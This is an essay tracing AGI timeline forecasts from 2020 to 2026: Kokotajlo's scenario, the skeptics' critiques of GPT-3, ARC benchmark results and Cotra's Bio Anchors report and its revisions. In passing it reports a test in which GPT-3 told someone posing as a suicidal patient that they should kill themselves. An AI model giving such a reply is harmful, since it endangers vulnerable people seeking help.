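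A year later Kokotajlo's median was 2030, four or five years earlier than before, but he had lowered his probability for the years up to 2025. He had learned that building a model 10,000 times larger would take a great deal of software engineering and new chip factories as well as money. He had left these obstacles out of his 2020 argument.

At about the same time he wrote down what he expected in the meantime. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, tells an imagined history of AI one year at a time. He wrote the history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis and continued to 2026. He fully expected events to diverge from it quickly, and he stopped before the story reached AGI. In outline, it runs as follows:

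- In 2022 large companies have models that handle images as well as text, and people pay for chatbots because they are fun.
- In 2023 the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and excitement is intense.
- In 2024 nobody trains anything substantially bigger, and the excitement fades.
- In 2025 AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts, and developers concentrate on letting models run longer before they answer.
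- In 2026 AI assistants finally do useful economic work, though the growth of the world economy has not sped up.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marks 19 as correct, 9 as partly correct or ambiguous and 7 as wrong. The share marked correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The marking took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and many of the predictions were as vague as "the hype is building". No one has marked a rival scenario from 2021 in the same way, so it is hard to know how many predictions a well-informed person would have got right.

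Some of the correct predictions were quite specific. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, 160 times as many as GPT-3. A reader of the evaluation gave a figure of 3 × 10^25 for Grok-2, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained in 2024. That is about 95 times GPT-3's figure, close to Kokotajlo's revised prediction and far below the 100,000-fold increase he had thought companies might manage within about five years when he posted in the thread.

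As far as outsiders can tell, he was also right that developers would stop concentrating on size. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that no leading company has carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, calls its uncertainty about this extremely wide.

The errors went in both directions. Kokotajlo's scenario predicted that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would ease as new factories opened, but neither happened. Scott Alexander, who later wrote another scenario with Kokotajlo, adds in *Introducing AI 2027* that the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen, and that AI beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The evaluation found the scenario more accurate on technology than on society, and if anything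 too cautious about AI's abilities. Kokotajlo had one of the earliest medians in the thread, yet he underestimated how quickly some abilities would arrive. He also expected too much too soon, since his 2020 curve peaked around 2025.

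## July 2020 to 2021: the case against reading GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence

nostalgebraist had complained in May that GPT-3's scores were too low to be exciting. Other critics thought that even excellent scores would say little about AGI. In July, as the demonstrations spread, the news article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020) also called the model "completely mindless" and said it would not bring true intelligence any closer. Over the next year several researchers argued for similar conclusions on quite different grounds. Some pointed to GPT-3's mistakes, others to the limits of learning from text, and others to the field's record of mistaking a local success for general progress.

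### Failures of ordinary reasoning

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the best-known attack, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), in *MIT Technology Review* in August. They accepted that the model wrote fluent English but argued that it understood too little about the world for its writing to be trusted. They asked it to continue short stories. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. That would not get the table through the doorway, and a table saw is built into a bench, so it can't cut a standing door.

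According to Marcus and Davis, GPT-3 had learned how people use words but nothing about the things the words refer to. Stories in which someone can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway tend to end badly, so the model supplied a bad ending without working out whether grape juice is dangerous. Another result in their full list of tests fits this explanation. When the person in the same story added bleach, GPT-3's ending only put them in hospital, a milder outcome than it gave for the harmless grape juice.

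Their point about the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3 matters most for forecasts. GPT-2 had failed at the same kinds of physical, social and psychological reasoning as GPT-3. OpenAI had then spent millions of dollars on GPT-3, a far larger model, which wrote better but was still unreliable. If that pattern continued, the next model would write even better without any improvement in its reasoning.

### What the tests could show

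Marcus and Davis still had no access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. He ran nearly all of their roughly 80 distinct prompts twice, once at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable next token, and once with some randomness. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 continuations, of which Marcus and Davis marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

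They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every prompt that the game handled reasonably and kept no count of them, so GPT-3 might have failed half of all such prompts or one in a hundred.

The examples in the article were also selected. On the second run of the table story, GPT-3 had the host take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success, but the article printed only the failure. For a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it left out a run that made sense and printed one that ended with someone founding the Cremation Association of North America. Some of the marks are debatable. In one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share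 a spoon, and it lost the point because, according to Marcus and Davis, people in restaurants don't do that.

GPT-3's defenders replied that the tests understated its abilities. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* objected in particular to temperature 0, the setting at which the program always picks the most probable next word. A story might have good continuations that begin with three different words, each with a probability of 20%, and bad ones that all begin with a fourth word, with a probability of 40%. Temperature 0 would then always produce a bad continuation, although sampling words in proportion to their probability would produce a good one 60% of the time. The commenter said that some of the errors people were sharing were of this kind, and that a user who generated several answers and ranked them would nearly always get the right one.

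The wording of the prompt also mattered. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong user retried problems that Marcus had used against GPT-2, with a prompt that set up a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 handled all of the problems well. Marcus and Davis had also found a wording that worked for the juice story. When they introduced it as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, GPT-3 chose the safe one, though a random guess would have been right half the time.

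They answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This objection is decisive for anyone thinking of relying on GPT-3 in 2020, because a user who must already know the answer to find the right prompt gains nothing from the model. It matters less to a forecaster, because if a fair rewording regularly produces the right answer, the model has at least part of the ability, and further training might make it dependable.

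### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however large it is. Their argument doesn't depend on any particular mistake such a system makes. They presented the paper in July at the main conference on computational linguistics, where, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, it won the prize for the best paper on that year's theme.

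They used "form" for whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page, and "communicative intent" for what a speaker wants to achieve with it. Intents concern something outside language, for example a window that the speaker wants somebody to open. The paper defines meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which expression e can evoke intent i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. A language model's training data contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argued that this leaves it no way to work out the pairs.

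They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that after similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

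In a narrower example, Bender and Koller argued that a model could train on every Java program on a public website and still be unable to execute one, because the text of a program doesn't include its inputs and outputs. They also cited experimental evidence that good scores can mislead. Google's BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of judging arguments, but its score fell to chance when other researchers added altered items so that telltale words no longer gave away the answers.

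The claim applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from images, from records of whether a conversation succeeded, or from unit tests, which are short programs that list the correct output for a given input. They also thought language models might become important components of a full solution.

Evidence against the claim is hard to specify. They discussed translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these systems ever matched ordinary translation systems, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding, and anyone can reinterpret any other success in the same way.

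Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, and said that readers supply the coherence out of habit. Most of the paper concerns other matters, such as energy use and prejudice in the training text, but they also warned that researchers trying to beat language tests with such models were not working on methods that capture meaning. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. If they were right, GPT-3's success could delay general language understanding by drawing people into the wrong line of work.

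### The wrong kind of learning

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had long argued that machines should learn by predicting what they observe, but he doubted that text contains enough to learn from. In October 2020 he wrote on Facebook that people had unrealistic expectations of GPT-3. He compared trying to build intelligent machines by enlarging language models to building a high-altitude aeroplane to reach the moon. The plane might set altitude records, but getting to the moon requires a completely different approach. *What does it mean when an AI fails* (Marcus, 2022) recounts that LeCun pointed to a test by the health company Nabla, in which someone posing as a patient asked GPT-3 whether to kill themselves and it replied that it thought they should.

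François Chollet, a Google engineer who had written a widely used software library for neural networks, had proposed a general standard for such disputes before GPT-3 existed. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence, which it defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A developer can make a system skilled at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score alone shows little about its intelligence. In simplified form, Chollet's measure is the difficulty of generalising to a new task divided by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience. By this measure, a program that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to reach the same score is less intelligent than the person.

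By this standard GPT-3's training on 300 billion tokens counts against it. Its few-shot scores would still be impressive if the tasks were new to it, but Brown and colleagues could not tell how new they were. Chollet's earlier test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), avoids this problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to another grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers doesn't help much, but people still find most of the puzzles easy.

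### Earlier false dawns

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, looked at the people making the predictions. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recalls that AI research has alternated since the 1950s between periods of confidence and periods of disappointment. She attributed the overconfidence to four fallacies:

- Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell cites descriptions of GPT-3 as an example. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had mocked this reasoning with the case of a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon.
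- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. In practice a computer can beat a chess champion more easily than it can match a small child's perception and movement.
- They use words like "read", "learn" and "understand" for what programs do, and then take the words literally. A program that beats people on a test called "reading comprehension" may not be able to do what people mean by reading.
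- They think of intelligence as something that happens entirely in the brain, which a computer could therefore reproduce without a body, feelings or a social life.

If the last of these is a fallacy, it undermines every forecast that compares a computer's speed with a brain's. The first applies more directly to GPT-3, but it shows only that it is unsafe to infer general progress from narrow success. Some narrow successes may still be first steps towards general intelligence. A critic who made the historical argument every year would be right until the year AGI arrived, and would have no warning of that year.

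### From a missing ability to a date

None of these works gives a date for AGI. An argument that GPT-3 lacks understanding describes one system in one year. To conclude that AGI is decades away, a critic must also show that AGI needs what GPT-3 lacks, that larger models will not acquire it, and that researchers will take decades to find another way. The critics argued at length for the first two claims but said little about the third. Bender and Koller's own exceptions show why the third claim matters. If the problem is that text has no connection to the world, developers could already supply one in 2020.

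The definition of AGI matters too. Irpan's requires a system to match people at 95% of economically valuable work, and a machine might do this without what Bender and Koller would call understanding. Their view does have practical consequences, because they predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, but an employer may not need a system that can pass one.

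The criticism could remove a reason for moving a forecast earlier. Ethan Perez's calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. He put a 25% chance on existing methods being enough. If the sceptics had persuaded him to drop that chance entirely and scale up the rest in proportion, his probability would have been spread at 1% a year, and the median implied by his description would have been sixteen years later, at 2070 instead of about 2054.

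### What happened to Marcus's prompts

By 2022 OpenAI had replaced the original GPT-3 with improved versions, and people began retrying the old prompts. Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, tried fifteen of them on the current model. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, he counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly he marked. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, he marked four as right and one as half right. The model now answered that the legs should come off the table and that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. It still failed on a story in which Penny advises Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, which it continued with "He will like a bottom."

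Alexander saw a cycle in which Marcus finds a failure, a bigger model fixes it and Marcus finds another. He stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, since a better version of ELIZA, the simple chatbot of the 1960s, would also fix some of its predecessor's mistakes without being intelligent. He claimed only that Marcus's examples couldn't prove there was a permanent barrier if bigger models kept fixing them within a year or two.

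Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 prompts from their 2020 list, including those GPT-3 had originally got right:

| | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (157 tests) | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 (80 tests) | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They pointed out that Alexander had retested only GPT-3's earlier failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline, and there had been some decline. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that seven frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined. In 2022 it answered five. But their own comparison is also weak, because with so few tests, chance alone could produce a difference of five percentage points or hide a gain of more than ten. They also marked strictly, failing one answer that was fine except for a suggestion to ask the waiter for a fork. They acknowledged that the bizarre continuations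 had become rarer and the remaining errors subtler.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of size. Alexander described the 2022 model as a bigger GPT-3, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had also trained with reinforcement learning. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) also raised the question of whether OpenAI had corrected particular answers, after GPT-3 began giving the same sensible reply every time to a question about a spurious correlation that had earlier made it ramble. Alexander had checked for this by trying a similar problem alongside each of Marcus's, and found no sign of it.

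In March 2023 a LessWrong user gave Alexander's fifteen prompts to GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that it answered all of them correctly. The prompts had been public for years by then, and one commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had included them in the training data. Another replied that rewording a couple of them had made no difference. This was a small check, but the published discussions mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them would not obviously have helped GPT-4.

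Marcus had meanwhile made a more general prediction. In his 2022 reply, he conceded that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but maintained that they still had no causal picture of the world. He offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find such failures. Both men thus expected particular mistakes to disappear and a determined critic to find new ones, but they disagreed about which mattered more.

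The critics' tests became harder. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists later trials of GPT-4 in 2023 and of OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, both on mathematics and science problems. One reader of the GPT-4 results defended such shifts, arguing that nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility, so people can only test for AGI by looking for important abilities that a model still lacks. Another reader answered that if some class of problems stays hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that the models keep failing.

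### An arithmetic problem for the octopus

In their paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", a prediction that is easy to check. By the time they presented the paper, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, answered every two-digit addition problem correctly when given examples in the prompt.

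They could reply that the examples supplied information beyond form, since they had allowed that cues in a prompt might do so. That would explain little, because most of GPT-3's skill at arithmetic came from its training, not the examples. They could also say that GPT-3 adds without knowing what "three" refers to. This may be true on their definition, but then a model's lack of meaning no longer predicts what it can't do, and gives a forecaster no reason to expect AGI to arrive later.

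### ARC from 2020 to 2026

ARC comes closer to the benchmark that the GPT-4 discussion called for. It stayed hard for several years. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and only 5% for GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

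The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since made harder versions of the test. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver has to find out by trial and error what to do in an unfamiliar game. People can solve all the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test was released. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30%. In September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working text. The 62.7% score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores.

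These results support part of Chollet's case. Over four years, larger models trained mainly on text raised the ARC score by five points, while scores on many other tests rose steeply. The large gain came with o3, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-3's kind of training was therefore not enough, as Chollet had said. But this use of reinforcement learning came within about five years of GPT-3 and built on the same sort of language model. A forecaster who took the low ARC scores of 2020 as a sign that AGI was many decades away would have overestimated how long at least this obstacle would last.

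### What the critics maintain

LeCun still holds his view, and Alliancy quotes him in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence. Marcus does too, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). His standard has always been reliability, which models that solve research-level mathematics can still fail to meet, but they no longer make the mistakes he first cited as evidence. Bender restated her position in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Her argument is about what text can teach in principle, so test scores were always unlikely to change it.

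Mitchell later tested newer models. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave people and models a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were given as text, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people did. But the rules the models stated relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's did. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they had to work from images.

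## September 2020: a forecast built on training compute

A few weeks after Marcus and Davis's article, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that gave a date for AGI, which GPT-3's critics had not done, and showed the calculation behind it. She presented it on LessWrong on 18 September in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). She asked readers not to circulate its charts, because many of the numbers were provisional and Open Philanthropy had not endorsed the conclusions. The report, "Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors", is usually called Bio Anchors and runs to over 200 pages with its appendices.

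Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. Cotra explained in Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that, if so, the foundation should spend more on AI and could work with existing laboratories and methods. If transformative AI was 40 to 80 years away, slower projects such as work with high-school students would look better.

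### From the brain to a training bill

Hans Moravec had asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. Cotra thought such forecasts gave dates that were too early, because a computer fast enough to run a brain would still lack the brain's program. Developers would have to find that program by training, so she added that cost. She asked when an AI project could afford to train a single model that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if copies of it worked everywhere.

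She started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Each synapse, a connection between two neurons, does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time it fires, about once a second. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so Carlsmith assumed that activity inside neurons adds little. The total is roughly 10^15 operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure.

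Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a brain. It could do without some human abilities, but engineers usually build less efficient things than evolution does. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and has fewer pixels.

The brain's speed does not settle how much training the model needs, so Cotra used six different comparisons, or anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives these figures for training with the methods of 2020:

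| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computation as a child's brain does in growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback comes after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
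| Long horizon | Feedback comes after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | It repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

The horizon is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every token, a program playing the video game StarCraft after about ten minutes, and an animal under natural selection only after years. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report. Many long tasks can be split into short ones, as when an essay is written sentence by sentence, but nobody knew whether scientific research could be.

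Cotra also had to decide how seriously to take the anchors that required the least compute. The lifetime anchor started from a brain running at 10^15 operations per second for 30 years, which comes to about 10^24 operations, only three times as many as GPT-3's training used. Cotra adjusted this figure upwards and still gave it little weight, since existing models needed far more practice than people. She also reasoned that if transformative AI cost only a million dollars, somebody would already have built it. Andy Jones had argued nearly the opposite that July, worrying that companies could already afford such a system and had not noticed. People who expected AGI within a few years told Cotra that her reasoning ruled out their view in advance, and she conceded that it partly did.

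### One anchor worked through

A simplified version of the short-horizon anchor shows how the report gets from operations to a year. The model performs 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times the brain's figure. A reader commenting on a later post by Cotra quotes the report's median for training data as 22 trillion data points. If each takes 32 seconds of experience, the middle of the short range on a logarithmic scale, training requires

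10^16 × (22 × 10^12) × 32 ≈ 7 × 10^30 operations

This is below the median in the table because the report works with wide probability distributions, not single values.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, so this run would have cost about $70 trillion. She expected the price of compute to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. The largest budget for a training run would be about $1 billion in 2025 and double every two to two and a half years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With 2.5 years for all three trends, the calculation runs as follows:

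| Year | Cost of the run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.4 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $275 billion | $4 billion |
| 2035 | $17 billion | $16 billion |

The run therefore becomes affordable in about 2035. A nine-hour horizon, in the middle of the medium range, makes the run a thousand times as expensive but delays it by only about eight years, to 2043, because the gap between cost and budget shrinks eightfold every 2.5 years. With a one-year horizon, the run becomes affordable in the early 2050s.

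The full model, with all the anchors and their uncertainties, gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded this to about 15% by 2036 and a median near 2050, which was roughly her overall opinion at the time. The combined guesses in the LessWrong thread a month earlier had a similar median, 2047.

The method is less precise than such a median suggests. The estimate of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra also varied the other inputs for Filan. Raising the starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the probability within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling the budget every year instead of every 2.5 years increased the probability by 2036 from 20% to 25%.

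She preferred this to extrapolating from AI's existing abilities because people disagreed so much about how to measure them. Some told her that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and had a thousand years to go. Others said that it had solved vision, hearing and language, and that only putting them together remained. Computation can at least be measured, though much of the disagreement returns in the choice of anchors.

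### What GPT-3 contributed

Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, about a year of it before the GPT-3 paper. She relied mainly on the scaling laws of January 2020 to estimate how much data a brain-sized model would need. She assumed that this amount grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. The scaling trend then continued to 175 billion parameters with GPT-3, which Cotra counted as corroboration.

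GPT-3's abilities played almost no part in the forecast. The anchors would have been the same if it had been bad at arithmetic and poetry. In 2022 Cotra explained that few-shot learning was weak evidence about the kind of learning she thought might take a lot of compute. A person who knows English and French understands a translation exercise after two examples, so a model's success at the same exercise doesn't show that it can learn a skill that takes people weeks to master.

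Cotra had published no earlier forecast from the same model, so the report can't show that GPT-3 changed her mind. Her 15% for 2036 is consistent with the nearest comparison, a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, which gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years. She told Filan that the foundation had already been acting on the possibility of an early date. GPT-3 may have influenced her judgement during the last weeks of work, but her forecast, the best known of 2020, mainly supplied an argument for what the foundation already believed.

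### Karnofsky's forecast of 2021

Karnofsky brought the argument to a wider audience on his blog, Cold Takes. In 2021 he forecast a more than 10% chance by 2036, and about a 50% chance by 2060, of AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In the post *Where AI forecasting stands today*, he based this on several technical reports and a survey of AI researchers, which implied about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. Open Philanthropy had commissioned many of the reports, so the agreement among these sources is less impressive than their number suggests.

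In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky found Cotra's forecast the most informative. He thought it was more likely to be too late than too early, but he kept his own dates close to it out of caution. To people who said that AGI needed fundamental breakthroughs, he replied that this would make the forecast too early only if researchers could not achieve those breakthroughs in several decades with plenty of money and computing power. He took more seriously the objection that compute might not be the bottleneck, because developers would also have to let a model practise tasks such as scientific research a huge number of times, which could be prohibitively hard.

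GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain by the report's measure, while a large model before 2020 was closer to a honeybee's. Luke Muehlhauser had used the honeybee in 2016 as evidence that hardware was not the obstacle. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had since compared bees with AI systems and concluded that AI could probably match the most impressive bee abilities found in the comparison. Karnofsky took this as a sign that brain size was a reasonable guide. This is a loose check, because nobody had trained a model to do everything a bee does.

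### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long warned that AGI could destroy humanity, rejected the whole method of forecasting AGI from biology. Scott Alexander paraphrases his argument in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In this paraphrase, people keep publishing estimates based on biology, and two years before the end of the world someone will publish another that puts AGI thirty years away and is no more informative than the earlier ones.

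Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, determines how much an AI developer needs. He also expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant, and thought a steady rate of algorithmic improvement could not represent such a change. He argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find them. His objection therefore implied earlier dates than Cotra's.

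Cotra had told Filan that someone could have made much the same argument in 1950 or 1960. In Alexander's paraphrase, her side answers that the method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. A fixed date can eventually prove right or wrong, so the report's forecast was not quite the useless kind that is always thirty years away. But the date's stability is no evidence that it is correct, and Yudkowsky's doubts about the anchors apply to it just as much.

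Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. Cotra had not claimed that transformative AI would come from one huge training run, or that her overall forecast was the year in which that run became affordable. In a separate post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard and defended the method as a way of setting limits on timelines.

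This is a good defence of a weaker claim. Training a giant network by trial and error is a crude way to build AI, so if the method would work at all, the year it becomes affordable is a rough latest date for transformative AI. That supports Karnofsky's view that it would probably arrive this century. But the argument gives little reason to prefer 2050 to 2035 as a median estimate, which is what many readers had gone to the report for.

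### Cotra's move to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had previously imagined a model that could do nearly all the work a person can do remotely, especially science. Her most important reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the rest. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

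The same change made a short horizon more plausible. A transformative model might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do if it was good at programming, for which developers have plenty of training data. She emphasised that she had seen little evidence in those two years that efficient learning of new skills had become easier to achieve, but she had changed her mind about whether the first transformative models would need it. She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with feedback after about one second.

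Other reasons were that deep learning had kept improving with scale when it could have stalled, and that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. Profitable AI products were also likely to attract more investment in chips and research than she had assumed in her trend lines. She had also underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the worked example, correcting that alone brings the date forward by almost three years.

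Some evidence pointed to a later date. Language models were less widely used commercially by 2022 than she had expected. Another reason for a later date was the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues. She had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, and the correction meant that a model of that size needed more data than she had assumed.

Much of the ten-year shift therefore came from changing which event she was forecasting and from further thought, so it is poor evidence of how much the AI systems of 2020 to 2022 had surprised her. Cotra also acknowledged that wanting to look consistent discouraged her from changing her forecast much. She felt pressure towards earlier dates too, because most of her friends expected AGI soon and people constantly told her that her dates were too late, and almost never that they were too early.

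### Which inputs held up

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that the report's assumptions had mostly held but that its date was about twenty years too late. He drew on work by John Crox, who had compared a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Tom Davidson built that version in 2023, adding the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

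Cotra's forecasts of spending and of the price of compute were fairly close, so she had more or less foreseen the huge investment in data centres. She left out changes in the length of training runs, but her larger error was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, they became 200% more efficient, so the compute needed for a given result fell by two thirds every year. Effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of compute and the efficiency of its use, grew 10.7 times a year against an expected 3.6 times. Compute alone grew as fast as the forecasters had expected compute and algorithms to grow together.

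Cotra had written that she had done very little research on this input. Her main source was an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. The study's own rate would already have been too low, and her adjustment took her further from the right figure. Alexander thinks this is because matching AlexNet had become easy and left little room for improvement, while the hardest tasks still left a lot.

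In the worked example, if algorithms triple in efficiency every year from 2020, the short-horizon run becomes affordable in about 2028 instead of 2035, and the run with a one-year horizon in about 2036 instead of the early 2050s. The algorithmic trend in this example moves the date by about as much as the choice of horizon, which had seemed the most contentious part of the report. Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

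nostalgebraist had come close to identifying the problem. His main criticism was that the report amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue, which Alexander considers mistaken. But he also complained that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster. He also objected that the model treated such rates as fixed numbers, which made it overconfident. By Alexander's reckoning, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

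Alexander measured the report against that same typical forecast. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense had not arrived by February 2026, so "twenty years too late" means later than other people's current predictions. The data can confirm or refute her trends, but can't yet show how much compute a transformative model needs.

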